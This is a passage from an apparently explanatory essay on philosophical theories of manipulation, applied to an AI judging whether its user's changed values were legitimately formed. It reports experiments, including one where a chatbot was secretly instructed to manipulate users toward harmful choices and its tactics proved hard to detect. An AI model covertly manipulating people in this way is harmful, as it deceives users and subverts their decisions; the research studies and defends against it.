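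Gorin's later definition sounds similar. In a 2018 essay quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls manipulation "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons" but adds that it need not bypass or subvert the person's rationality. His 2014 paper explains why with the example of Green, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues persuasively for them whether or not she supports them, and wins the votes of people who mostly oppose her climate policy. Even if the popular policies are also the right ones and the voters choose her for good reasons, Gorin thinks she manipulated them, since she chose her arguments because they would work, not because they were good.

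Hanna and Renzo focus on what happens to the target's deliberation, while Gorin focuses on how the influencer chooses what to say. For Ana's AI, the effect on deliberation matters more. If Ana's friend had been as calculating as Green, she might reasonably feel used, but his arguments for the new cause would be no weaker.

### Nudges and framing

Nudges are a hard test for all three readings. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that somebody deliberately builds into a choice so that people choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food at eye level nudges customers towards it. A surgeon can also nudge patients by choosing how to describe an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if the surgeon says that 90 per cent survive than if he says that 10 per cent die, although both statements give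 the same information.

Gorin imagines a doctor who uses this framing effect against a patient's wishes. Ms Jackson is ninety and has at most six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening, because she does not consider any treatment futile if it might improve her health or prolong her life. Her doctor disagrees and has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to upset her. He tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, and she turns it down. If he had mentioned that 90 per cent survive, she would have kept demanding it.

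Ms Jackson thought about the risk and made a decision, so the doctor did not strictly bypass her deliberation. He exploited a weakness that was already in her reasoning, and this led her away from what she cared about most. Framing can also have the opposite effect. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient who struggles to act on her considered judgments, and a doctor who words the options so that she chooses in line with them. Gorin calls this manipulation too, but thinks there is nothing wrong with it.

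Defenders of nudges often argue that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. A doctor explaining a risk has to give the survival rate, the death rate, or both, and if she gives both, she must put one first. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. They conclude that choosing the influence deliberately cannot be manipulative, since people will be influenced anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse what Jones did. Similarly, people's constant exposure to accidental non-rational influences does not by itself entitle anyone to use such influences on purpose.

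The reply shows that unavoidability is not enough to justify a nudge. But it does not show that deliberate framing is wrong, or settle which uses of an unavoidable influence are acceptable. People object to Jones because he harmed his rival to get ahead. If he had used the crush of the crowd to push a stranger back from the closing door, nobody would object.

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas distinguishes harnessing irrationality from subverting rationality. An influence harnesses irrationality if it works partly through an irrational process, and subverts rationality if it leaves the person reasoning less rationally than she otherwise would have. Suppose a patient will be swayed by whichever figure she hears first. A surgeon who picks the order harnesses this weakness, but the patient may reason no worse than if he had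 tossed a coin. So the unavoidability argument offers some defence against the charge that the surgeon impaired her deliberation, but none against the charge that he used a non-rational influence.

It also reveals a gap in Hanna's definition, which does not specify what the deliberation must be worse than. The patient deliberates no worse than she would with a randomly chosen frame, but worse than she would if the surgeon had helped her see that the two figures mean the same thing. The problem is greater for values, because Ana would have met some friends and watched some films whatever happened, so there is no uninfluenced version of her whose deliberation could serve as the standard.

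### Nudges that improve reasoning

Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, argues that some nudges do not bypass reasoning. These nudges, which he calls "nudges to reason", change minds by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. One of his examples concerns false rumours about President Obama's health care reform. Corrections from Republicans worked on liberals and conservatives alike. Republicans had no political motive to defend the reform, so their word was better evidence than that of its supporters. Choosing a Republican to deliver the correction is a nudge, but it appeals to the audience's sensible habit of considering who is speaking.

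Levy counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, whether or not the person is conscious of it. He acknowledges that this criterion has limits. For example, evolution may have given people a tendency to raise many false alarms because missing a real danger was so harmful. A nudge that triggered this tendency might lead someone to the truth on a particular occasion, but Levy could not defend it as an appeal to reason. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), a reply to a critic, Levy also allows that some uses of nudges to reason may threaten autonomy.

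Levy (2019) later makes the bolder claim, in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, that well-designed nudges in general give people reasons. Customers may take food placed at eye level as implicitly recommended, and following recommendations is often rational.

Douglas doubts that people recognise a recommendation in such cases. He compares them to someone who assumes that every receipt she finds on the ground was dropped to recommend the shop. Even if she is right once, she has not recognised a recommendation, because she would have assumed the same about any receipt. Douglas cites a field experiment at a railway station in which a nudge towards healthy food worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed their purpose. Only 3 of 91 participants could identify the nudge afterwards. The customers seem to have responded to where the food was rather than to anyone's opinion of it.

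Douglas also argues that the defence of nudges has implausible implications. He imagines prison staff who openly spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the cafeteria, where prisoners cannot avoid it, because the prisoners drink too little. The hormone has a stronger effect on prisoners who are more dehydrated, so their response closely follows their reasons to drink, and drinking serves their own ends. By the standards that Levy and others use to defend nudges, the staff are treating the prisoners as rational agents, which most people would find hard to believe. Douglas leaves defenders of nudges to either explain what makes the spray different or accept that it treats the prisoners as rational agents.

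If a similar drug acted on Ana's values, making her more sympathetic whenever she saw more severe suffering, her sympathy would respond to something many people regard as a reason. Yet it would be strange to say that someone who gave her the drug without her consent had persuaded her.

Ordinary nudges, however, seem to have little power over values. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, reviewed the evidence on when nudges work and concluded that people cannot be nudged into something they do not want. Ms Jackson's doctor changed her decision about one treatment, but not how much she cared about staying alive. The debate about nudges is therefore of limited help with Ana's case. A nudge can be defended as helping people get what they already want, but that defence does not apply when the influence changes what they want.

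### Which reasons?

Anyone who claims that manipulation makes people respond badly to reasons must specify which reasons they mean. Gorin distinguishes two answers. On the narrow one, a person's rational capacities exist to help her achieve her ends, given her present beliefs, values and preferences. On the wide one, they should guide her towards whatever there is most reason to do, whether or not she recognises those reasons.

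He separates the narrow and wide answers with the story of Jacques, who believes that only God gives life meaning and that a meaningless life is not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and ends his life. His reasoning worked properly on the narrow answer, because his decision followed from his beliefs and values, but it failed on the wide answer, because God's nonexistence would arguably give nobody a reason to die.

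Neither answer works well for a change in ultimate values. On the narrow answer, the AI must choose between Ana's values before the change and her values after it. By her old values, taking money away from anti-poverty work is a mistake, so even her friend's patient arguments led her to the wrong conclusion. By her new values, she should move the money, and that would be true even if the group had converted her. The wide answer avoids this choice, but it requires the AI to know how much each cause really matters, and the test was supposed to be neutral on that question. Anyone who accepts the sceptical argument about values would add that there are no reasons to track at the level of ultimate values.

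A more modest test would examine only Ana's ability to reason, not whether she reached the right values. Gorin's list of rational capacities includes checking one's beliefs for logical errors, weighing options, revising beliefs and values in light of new information, and acting on one's own judgment. Influences that leave people exhausted, or too frightened to consider an objection, damage their reasoning about any cause. An AI could count such damage against a new value without judging whether the new cause is better than the old one.

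Even this test isn't completely neutral. A novice in a religious order may give up outside company and treat her doubts as temptations, and she may value that discipline for its own sake. An AI that treated her closed mind as damage would be relying on the value of open inquiry, which she no longer shares. The test also doesn't protect her from a highly skilled persuader, who could mislead her without damaging her capacities.

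With those limits, the impairment reading can settle two of Ana's five cases. It supports accepting the change her friend brought about, since he gave her months to raise objections and answered or granted them. It also supports discounting the change brought about by the group, whose members cut her off from her old friends, the people most likely to question what she was hearing. Each proof of commitment they extracted made it harder for her to consider that she might be wrong. Flattery alone would be a weaker reason to discount the change, since people can enjoy compliments and still think clearly.

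The documentary case remains undecided. If the film misrepresented the facts, or if Ana still cannot think calmly about anything else, the AI has some reason for doubt. But if the film was accurate and she can now discuss the cause sensibly, the remaining question is whether the cause deserves the weight she gives it. The chatbot case is no easier to judge. Ana reasoned normally about the true statements the chatbot gave her, and one cannot say that its omissions impaired her reasoning without knowing what it should have included.

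Hanna, Gorin and Renzo all define manipulation as intentional or deliberate, so on their definitions nobody manipulated Ana through the video feed. Her AI could drop that condition, because damage to a person's ability to reason is just as great when nobody intended it. It would then need evidence that the feed had affected how well she could think, not just what she thought about.

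## Hidden influence

If Ana found out that an acquaintance had secretly arranged for her to see the harrowing documentary, she might feel used, even if she had thought clearly about the film afterwards. The hidden-influence account explains her reaction by defining manipulation as influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this view with autonomy: if autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, they cannot do so when they don't notice the influence. The account would also suit Ana's AI, which could look for signs of concealment without deciding which cause deserves the money.

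### What the influencer hides

Theorists disagree about what has to be hidden. In an early version of the account from 1981, the political theorist Alan Ware held that the target lacks knowledge or understanding of how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum developed an especially influential version in their 2019 work on online technology. For them, a hidden influence is one that people don't consciously notice and couldn't easily discover if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. The hiding must succeed, so a target who sees through the scheme has faced only attempted manipulation. Somebody must also have intended to hide the influence, which excludes things that affect people by accident.

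In 2005, Alan Strudler described a narrower case, in which the manipulator changes someone's behaviour through a series of steps that works only because she doesn't know about it. Strudler called this a sufficient condition for manipulation, not a complete account of it, so he could accept that some manipulation happens in the open.

Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield think that manipulators hide their intentions. Belohrad (2019) writes that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. Whitfield defines manipulation as an intentional attempt to make someone want, prefer, intend or do something different, by methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable. His examples in *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022) include a lobbying organisation that prints its marketing material to look like utility bills, and a committee that redraws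 an electoral map to confine the opposition's support to fewer districts. Everyone may guess what the committee is doing, but it can cite another reason for the boundaries.

The versions lead to different verdicts on the same conduct. Suppose a member of Ana's group befriends her only because the group wants her fund's money. She notices every compliment and knows that compliments make people more agreeable. Ware would have to ask whether she understands how this friendship is affecting her. Belohrad would call it manipulation at once, because the member is only pretending to want a friend. But if the members are sincere believers who like Ana and openly want her to join, they have no secret intention, so Belohrad's version implies that they did not manipulate her, even if they cut her off from everyone who disagreed with them.

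### Manipulation in the open

Many familiar manipulative tactics are easy to notice. A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone is open about what she wants, and so are adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Anne Barnhill gives the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her repeatedly over a weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear". Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Most people would call this a manipulative guilt trip, even if Janice knows exactly what her father is doing.

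In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Michael Klenk adds an example about what someone wants from life. Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt whether she should remain childless. If the advertisements caused her doubts, her expertise did not protect her, although she might have reconsidered the question at thirty without them, as people often do.

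Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum deny that such cases are manipulation. In their view, a person who sees the influence but cannot resist it has been coerced, while a person who could have resisted it has simply acted on bad reasons. Belohrad also classifies open cases as coercion. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that this defines coercion too broadly. People are not usually to blame for what they do under coercion, but nobody would excuse an adulterer because the seduction was obvious. Cohen also mentions doctors who meet charming drug company sales representatives. The charm affects what the doctors prescribe even though they know what the representatives want, but it would be odd to say that anyone forced them.

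The reply also says that the person acted on bad reasons, which creates a difficulty for Ana's AI. If the group pressed her openly and she could have refused, the hidden-influence account gives the AI no reason to discount her new value. Yet the group is one of the clear cases that a usable test has to reject. The AI would need a further account of bad reasons or of pressure, and its judgment would then depend mostly on that account.

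Klenk also objects to making manipulation depend on whether the target notices. Suppose a car dealer tells a customer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see him in the expensive model, and the customer recognises the appeal to his pride. If manipulation must stay hidden from its target, the dealer did not manipulate this customer, even though he would have treated a more gullible one the same way. Klenk thinks this view wrongly makes the nature of the dealer's act depend on the customer's reaction, and that it even suggests victims are at fault for failing to notice. Defenders of the view could instead define manipulation as attempted hidden influence, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject that definition.

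This objection matters less to an AI judging a value than to someone judging the dealer. If the customer saw through the appeal and chose the car for its large boot, the dealer's attempt is no reason to doubt the choice. The AI still has a problem, because noticing an influence does not always stop it. Cohen describes a daughter who easily sees that her mother is making her feel guilty over a trivial matter, but reluctantly admits that it works on her anyway.

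Whitfield replies to the open cases that a manipulator needs only plausible deniability, not secrecy. This fits Janice's father fairly well, since he can say he was only telling her how her parents felt. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that nagging and peer pressure work, or count as manipulation, only when the influencer can deny his intentions. The teenager has no innocent explanation to offer and doesn't need one. Deniability would also be an awkward standard for an AI to apply, because the AI will find the manipulator's innocent explanation in the record too. It will need other evidence to tell Janice's father from a parent who is simply worried.

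### Hidden and harmless

Not all hidden influence is manipulation. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists in an operation. The patient doesn't notice what the nurse does to him, but the nurse isn't trying to hide it and does him no wrong. Those who define manipulation as hidden influence can answer that they meant only deliberately concealed influence on people's decisions. Cohen points out that keeping one's purposes to oneself isn't enough for manipulation either, since a customer who doesn't tell a vendor why she is buying something hasn't manipulated him.

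Values are a harder case. Suppose parents who want their son to love reading leave good books around the house and never mention why. He doesn't notice the plan, and as a child he could hardly have discovered it. Years later he reads for pleasure every day. His parents intended the influence and concealed it, so it meets Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, but few people would think his love of books any less his own. Strudler's formula gives a better result if the boy would have picked up the books even after learning of the plan.

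### The disclosure test

Strudler's formula suggests asking whether the influence would still have worked if the person had known about it. Belohrad accepts that a victim sometimes sees through a manipulator, and asks instead whether the manipulator could be truly explicit about her intentions. Some AI developers have written similar questions into the rules for their models.

Cohen gives two replies to Belohrad. First, a guilt trip works because somebody acts it out. A mother who merely announced that she could make her daughter feel guilty would not have tried the tactic, so it would prove little if her announcement failed. Second, some influences still work when fully disclosed. There is growing evidence that a placebo can help even when the doctor tells the patient that it is one, which is known as an open-label placebo.

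Ana's friend would pass either version of the test, since he told her what he hoped she would conclude. The group would probably have less success if a member said, "we praise you so that you will find it hard to leave." The documentary's director could safely admit that he wanted to horrify people into caring, because most viewers would already assume so. The video feed might also pass, because many people keep watching such feeds even though they know the feeds select whatever keeps them watching.

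If an influence works only while it is concealed, the AI has some reason to doubt its legitimacy, but an influence that still works once disclosed may also be objectionable. Harmless influences can depend on concealment too. A boy who learned that his parents had planned his love of books might refuse to read out of stubbornness, and someone who hears "I am trying to change what you care about" may resist a good argument she would otherwise have accepted.

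### Experiments with disclosure

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether telling people that an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant.

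Nearly 95 per cent of the participants who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. But the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may persuade people whoever the author is. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm views. Their result suggests that the messages' effect did not depend on hiding the author, but participants did not learn from the label how the messages worked or what anyone hoped to gain from them.

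Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a much fuller disclosure in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions for someone who asked about managing money. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the tactic named and explained, and the hidden aim it might serve.

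Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who used it. After adjusting for topic, Smith and colleagues put the difference at 12.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), with a standardised effect of half a standard deviation. DISARM users also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased, but few confronted it. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages, and in about 40 per cent they continued the conversation without resisting.

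This is good evidence that the chatbot's influence depended largely on what it concealed. DISARM revealed the tactics and the hidden aims together, so it is less clear which disclosure made the difference. Learning that an adviser is working against you is a good reason to distrust it, whatever tactics it uses. The experiment also didn't test the same warnings on honest advice, so some of the effect may have come from the word "manipulative", which might make people discount sound arguments too. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure led people to give biased advice too much weight or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Their own experiment lasted one session and measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether disclosure would protect someone's values over months.

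### Concealment as evidence

The account is useful to an AI judge mainly because concealment often leaves traces. People who hide their aims tend to tell different stories to different audiences, and the same inbox may contain more than one of them. An organiser might write to Ana that he only wants her company, then accidentally copy her into a message about getting hold of her fund. Her AI might also discover that one person runs several of the accounts that praised her, or that someone had paid a supposedly independent adviser. Any of these discoveries would be a reason to investigate her new value, however good the cause was.

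However, people seldom know exactly why their values changed. Ana may believe that her friend's argument about bad luck persuaded her, when his patience and good humour influenced her just as much. If every influence she could not identify counted as hidden, nearly all value changes would be suspect. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum avoid this result by allowing people to rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers can guess roughly why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture, even if they know no psychology. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to require the pictures to get people to drink instead of smoke.

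This refinement protects Ana's friend, but it makes the video feed hard to fault. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion and hostility towards outsiders. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away more resentful of the media and the Left. If Ana understood her feed as well as Marianne does, its influence would not be hidden from her, but it might change her values just as much. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that defenders of this view could distinguish knowing in the abstract that something is manipulating you from being aware of it while you are absorbed. The distinction is plausible, but an AI could rarely tell from a viewing history which kind of awareness Ana had.

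The chatbot presents a different difficulty. Ana can read every word of the conversation, and her AI may have a complete copy, but she cannot see why the chatbot chose those words or which facts it left out. Smith and colleagues found that the text alone was a poor guide even when they knew that a chatbot was manipulative. Two of them independently labelled 100 of its replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that they tried as a classifier scored no more than about 0.11 against their labels. DISARM worked because it took its labels from a plan that the researchers had made the chatbot write before each reply. Ana's AI would not normally have access to such a plan, and the chatbot may not have written one. A system that had learned from experience which phrasings change people's minds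 might succeed for reasons that its operators did not understand, in which case Ana would not know what had changed her values even if they told her everything they knew.

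## Exploited weaknesses: trickery, pressure and mistakes

Janice's father hid nothing when he kept telling her how frightened her parents would be, but he knew where she was vulnerable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. He first included pressure as a third method, but dropped it because he thought pressure is manipulative only when the influencer targets a weakness, expecting it to leave the person unable to resist. On this view, Janice's father manipulated her if he was counting on her guilt.

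In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin instead asked whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, roughly what they would be presumed to want. Janice's father would pass this test, since he deceived nobody. The second question has no clear answer in Ana's case, because her friend's arguments and the group's flattery both went against what she wanted before and fit what she wants now.

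Later philosophers developed the two halves of Rudinow's definition separately. Some explained manipulation as trickery and others as pressure.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

According to the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty mental state. This can be a false belief, as in deception, or a faulty desire, emotion or pattern of attention. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) sets out an ideal for each of these states and defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of one of these ideals.

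Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them when, and only when, they are relevant. A charity fundraiser can therefore manipulate donors without lying, by not mentioning that most of their money goes on salaries and other overheads. Desires should match what a person believes she has reason to do. In one story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. If they really conditioned him, he wanted to move without believing he had any reason to. Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Noggle imagines Jack and Jill discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, because anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her worry is reasonable but irrelevant to the decision they are discussing.

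Shakespeare's Iago uses several of these methods on Othello. He insinuates that Othello's wife, Desdemona, is having an affair with Cassio, until Othello treats trifles as evidence, such as a lost handkerchief found in Cassio's possession. Iago keeps Othello's attention on whatever supports the suspicion and inflames a jealousy that would be appropriate only if the suspicion were true. Othello ends up with a false belief, a preoccupation with misleading details and an unfounded rage, and he murders Desdemona. The account explains well why people call Iago a manipulator. But Iago did not have to change what Othello cared about. When Othello learns the truth, his own values lead him to condemn what he has done. There may be no similar discovery that would turn Ana against her new cause.

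Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator tricks people by knowingly offering "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". This fits the handkerchief example, but Noggle objects that some manipulators, such as Skinner's students, offer no reasons.

Anne Barnhill added in 2014 that manipulation makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. That is true of Othello, but it doesn't help much with a charitable fund. Ana gains nothing for herself from either cause, so a group that tricked her into supporting the new one need not have left her worse off. Barnhill can still call this manipulation because she says only "typically", but then the AI must decide the case on other grounds.

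Under the trickery account, an appeal to feeling is not always manipulative. Noggle gives the example of someone who vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. The speaker uses non-rational means, but tries to bring the listener closer to the ideal. The documentary may have done the same for Ana.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition can capture manipulation, and argues that manipulation need not leave anything faulty in the person manipulated. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), he describes a beggar who watches a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father, who is in no hurry, already has his hand in his pocket and wants to set his children an example. The father gives willingly and in line with his own values, although the beggar has manoeuvred him into it. The case is a problem for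 Noggle's definition, but an AI acting for the father would have no reason to discount his generosity.

Another of Cohen's examples should worry the AI more. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D rather than A, so she persuades her to choose B, then C, then D, giving a reasonable argument at each step but never mentioning that D is the goal. Gabby doesn't mind whether she ends up with A or D, so she isn't harmed. But a recruiter could use the same method on someone who would have refused D at the start. If Ana's group asked for one small proof of commitment after another, an AI that examined each request separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

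### Pressure and worn-down resistance

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail often involve no trick. On the pressure account, they are manipulative because they attach a penalty to refusal without going as far as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). A physician makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward and difficult. Joel Feinberg similarly placed influences on a spectrum of force, with outright compulsion at one end, then coercion, and manipulation towards the other end with persuasion, enticement and simple requests.

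Most of these writers held only that some manipulation is pressure. Cohen also doubts that the amount of pressure separates manipulation from coercion. A gang member who threatens to beat someone up unless he hands over his shoes is coercing him. A rich man who likes toying with people might offer a million dollars for the same shoes, which many people would find harder to refuse than the threat. Yet people would call the offer manipulative at worst.

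Pressure usually changes what people do before it changes what they value. Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient takes the drug without coming to believe in it. If Ana were in his position, she would be instructing her AI reluctantly, and her values would not have changed. But people who repeatedly act as if they cared about something may come to care about it, so pressure can eventually lead to a new value.

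Michael Cholbi suggests that persistent pressure might work through ego depletion, the psychological theory that resisting temptation uses up a limited capacity for self-control. A manipulator could wear someone down until she forms intentions that don't reflect her considered values. Large replication studies have since found little or no sign of ego depletion in the laboratory, so this mechanism is doubtful. Cholbi's point about manipulation doesn't depend on it, because people can be too tired to argue even if self-control doesn't run out.

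### The Mistake Account

Rudinow's "or" leaves open why trickery and pressure should count as the same thing. Noggle's answer, the Mistake Account, in *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025) is that both work by inducing a mistake. The victim of a trick makes the mistake of adopting a faulty mental state. The victim of pressure makes an akratic, or weak-willed, choice, taking the option she herself judges to be worse.

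Cohen explains the reasoning behind the claim about pressure, which Noggle had already made in a 2020 paper. If an influencer offers someone so much that complying becomes her best option, or threatens so much that it becomes her least bad one, it is rational for her to comply. Manipulative pressure is too weak to make complying rational, and succeeds only because she overreacts to it. For example, a mother chooses against her own judgement if she buys her son a new phone to stop his nagging, while believing that he shouldn't have one and that a quiet evening isn't worth the price.

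Cohen replies with an example of Barnhill's. A couple are discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. The parent who wants to go calls out to ask the children whether they would like to, and they cheer. The other parent correctly decides that going is now better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation by pressure, but the reluctant parent has made no mistake. In another of Cohen's cases, a man dithers over a decision although everyone can see which option is best by his own standards. A friend who worries that he will miss his chance badgers him until he shouts that he'll take that option, which is the correct choice. Cohen adds that being ready to be swayed is a healthy part of social life, because other people often see things that they can't explain at the time. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether people will find his claim about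 weakness of will convincing.

The Mistake Account may therefore be too narrow as a definition. That matters less for an AI serving the reluctant parent. The parent really has concluded that the family should go, so the AI should book the campsite.

The claim about weakness of will has a different limitation when applied to legitimate value change. A person who acts against her own judgement still holds that judgement. If Ana moved the money while believing that the old programmes deserved it more, her values would not have changed, and her AI would have good reason to check with her once the pressure had eased. But once she believes that the new cause matters more, funding it is no longer weak-willed, even if the group first pressed her hard to do it. On this account, the steps that led her to that belief might still be at fault, but weakness of will could not be a reason to fault the new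 value.

### The influencer's standard or the correct one

Iago knows that Desdemona is faithful, but many influencers believe what they say, and philosophers disagree about whether such people can manipulate. Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to move someone away from what the influencer considers ideal for her. Mills's account also relies on the influencer's own standard. It implies that a racist who stirs up fear of another race, sincerely thinking the fear justified, does not manipulate his listeners. Noggle accepts this, and adds that the sincere racist may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to share the fear.

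Noggle defended the influencer's standard by comparing manipulation with lying. A person lies if they say something they believe is false, even if it turns out to be true. Noggle also thought that people can follow a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it, and that they know their own intentions better than they know what is true or fitting.

Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein prefer an objective standard, under which the resulting state must actually be faulty. Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that a view like Noggle's must take into account whether the influencer's ideals are valid. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

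Ana's AI doesn't have to settle how to use the word. The racist's sincerity affects how much to blame him, but his listeners' fear is unfounded whether he was sincere or not. If Desdemona had been unfaithful without Iago's knowing it, Iago would still have set out to deceive Othello, but Othello's belief would have been true. An AI deciding how much weight a state of mind deserves should therefore check whether that state is in fact faulty. But Noggle turned to the influencer's standard partly because he doubted that anyone could formulate the objective one. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and about which facts are relevant to a decision.

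### Can an ultimate value be faulty?

That difficulty is greatest for the things people care about for their own sake. A belief is faulty if it is false, and fear is unfitting if there is no danger, but it is much less clear what could make Ana's concern for her new cause faulty. Calling her concern excessive, like calling her horror at the documentary excessive, depends on a judgment about how much the cause matters.

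Noggle avoids this problem for desires by judging them against the person's own beliefs about what she has reason to do. That works for Skinner, who had no reason to edge towards the door and did not think he had one. But Ana believes she has a stronger reason to fund the new cause, and she wants to fund it, so her desire meets the ideal. The group could have changed her beliefs about her reasons along with her desires, and the more thoroughly it did so, the less mismatch there would be between them.

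Judging whether Ana gives the new cause the right amount of attention is no easier. In another of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves. Their agreement settles how much weight his preference deserves, but Ana has no agreement that fixes how much the new cause should count against poverty in her city.

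An AI can look for faults in the beliefs, feelings and circumstances that supported the new value while it was forming, without judging the cause. Suppose the group told Ana that her old friends had been mocking her charity work. The AI may be able to check that claim against her messages, whatever the merits of the cause. If the claim was a lie and was why she stopped listening to those friends, the AI has a reason for doubt even if everything the group said about the cause was accurate.

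Ana's attention may also have been distorted in a way the AI can recognise, even though it can't determine how much thought the old programmes deserved. If she used to read their reports every month and has opened none since she joined the group, she may have stopped caring about them without ever comparing the two causes. The video feed could have had the same effect, and on the objective standard it wouldn't matter that nobody intended it.

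Guilt is harder to assess. If the members made Ana feel guilty for phoning an old friend, most people would call the guilt misplaced, since she had wronged nobody. But if she now believes that loyalty to the group forbids such calls, her guilt fits her new beliefs, and the AI could call it misplaced only by rejecting that belief. Exhaustion is easier to assess because the AI doesn't have to judge her beliefs. If she promised the money at two in the morning after hours of argument, her AI can doubt the promise without any opinion about where the money should go. That doubt should fade if she repeats the instruction months later when she is rested.

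Such faults count against a value only if the value depended on them. Nearly everyone has come to care about something partly through a mistake, such as a misremembered statistic. The AI could correct the mistake and see whether Ana changes her mind. This test isn't decisive, because a person can keep a value after its original cause is gone, as the child kept loving chess after the candy stopped.

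The trickery account has most trouble with the group's flattery and its isolation of Ana, which are the group's most conspicuous features. Flattery may leave no false belief behind because, as Cohen points out, a manipulator can offer only praise he sincerely means. Isolation matters because Ana's old friends might have corrected her other mistakes, but it is not itself a faulty state of mind. If the group told no lies, let her sleep and praised only what it admired, the trickery account would give her AI little reason for doubt, even though nobody was left to disagree with her. The impairment reading of the bypassing account handles this case better because it treats the loss of those friends as damage to her deliberation.

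### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans exploiting people's weaknesses, but only by AI systems, so it would not cover Ana's group. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The article does not define "manipulative". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the system must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made. This must be reasonably likely to cause significant harm to her or someone else.

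According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's first proposal for the ban covered only subliminal techniques. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covered manipulative and deceptive techniques, and systems that distort behaviour even if no one intended it.

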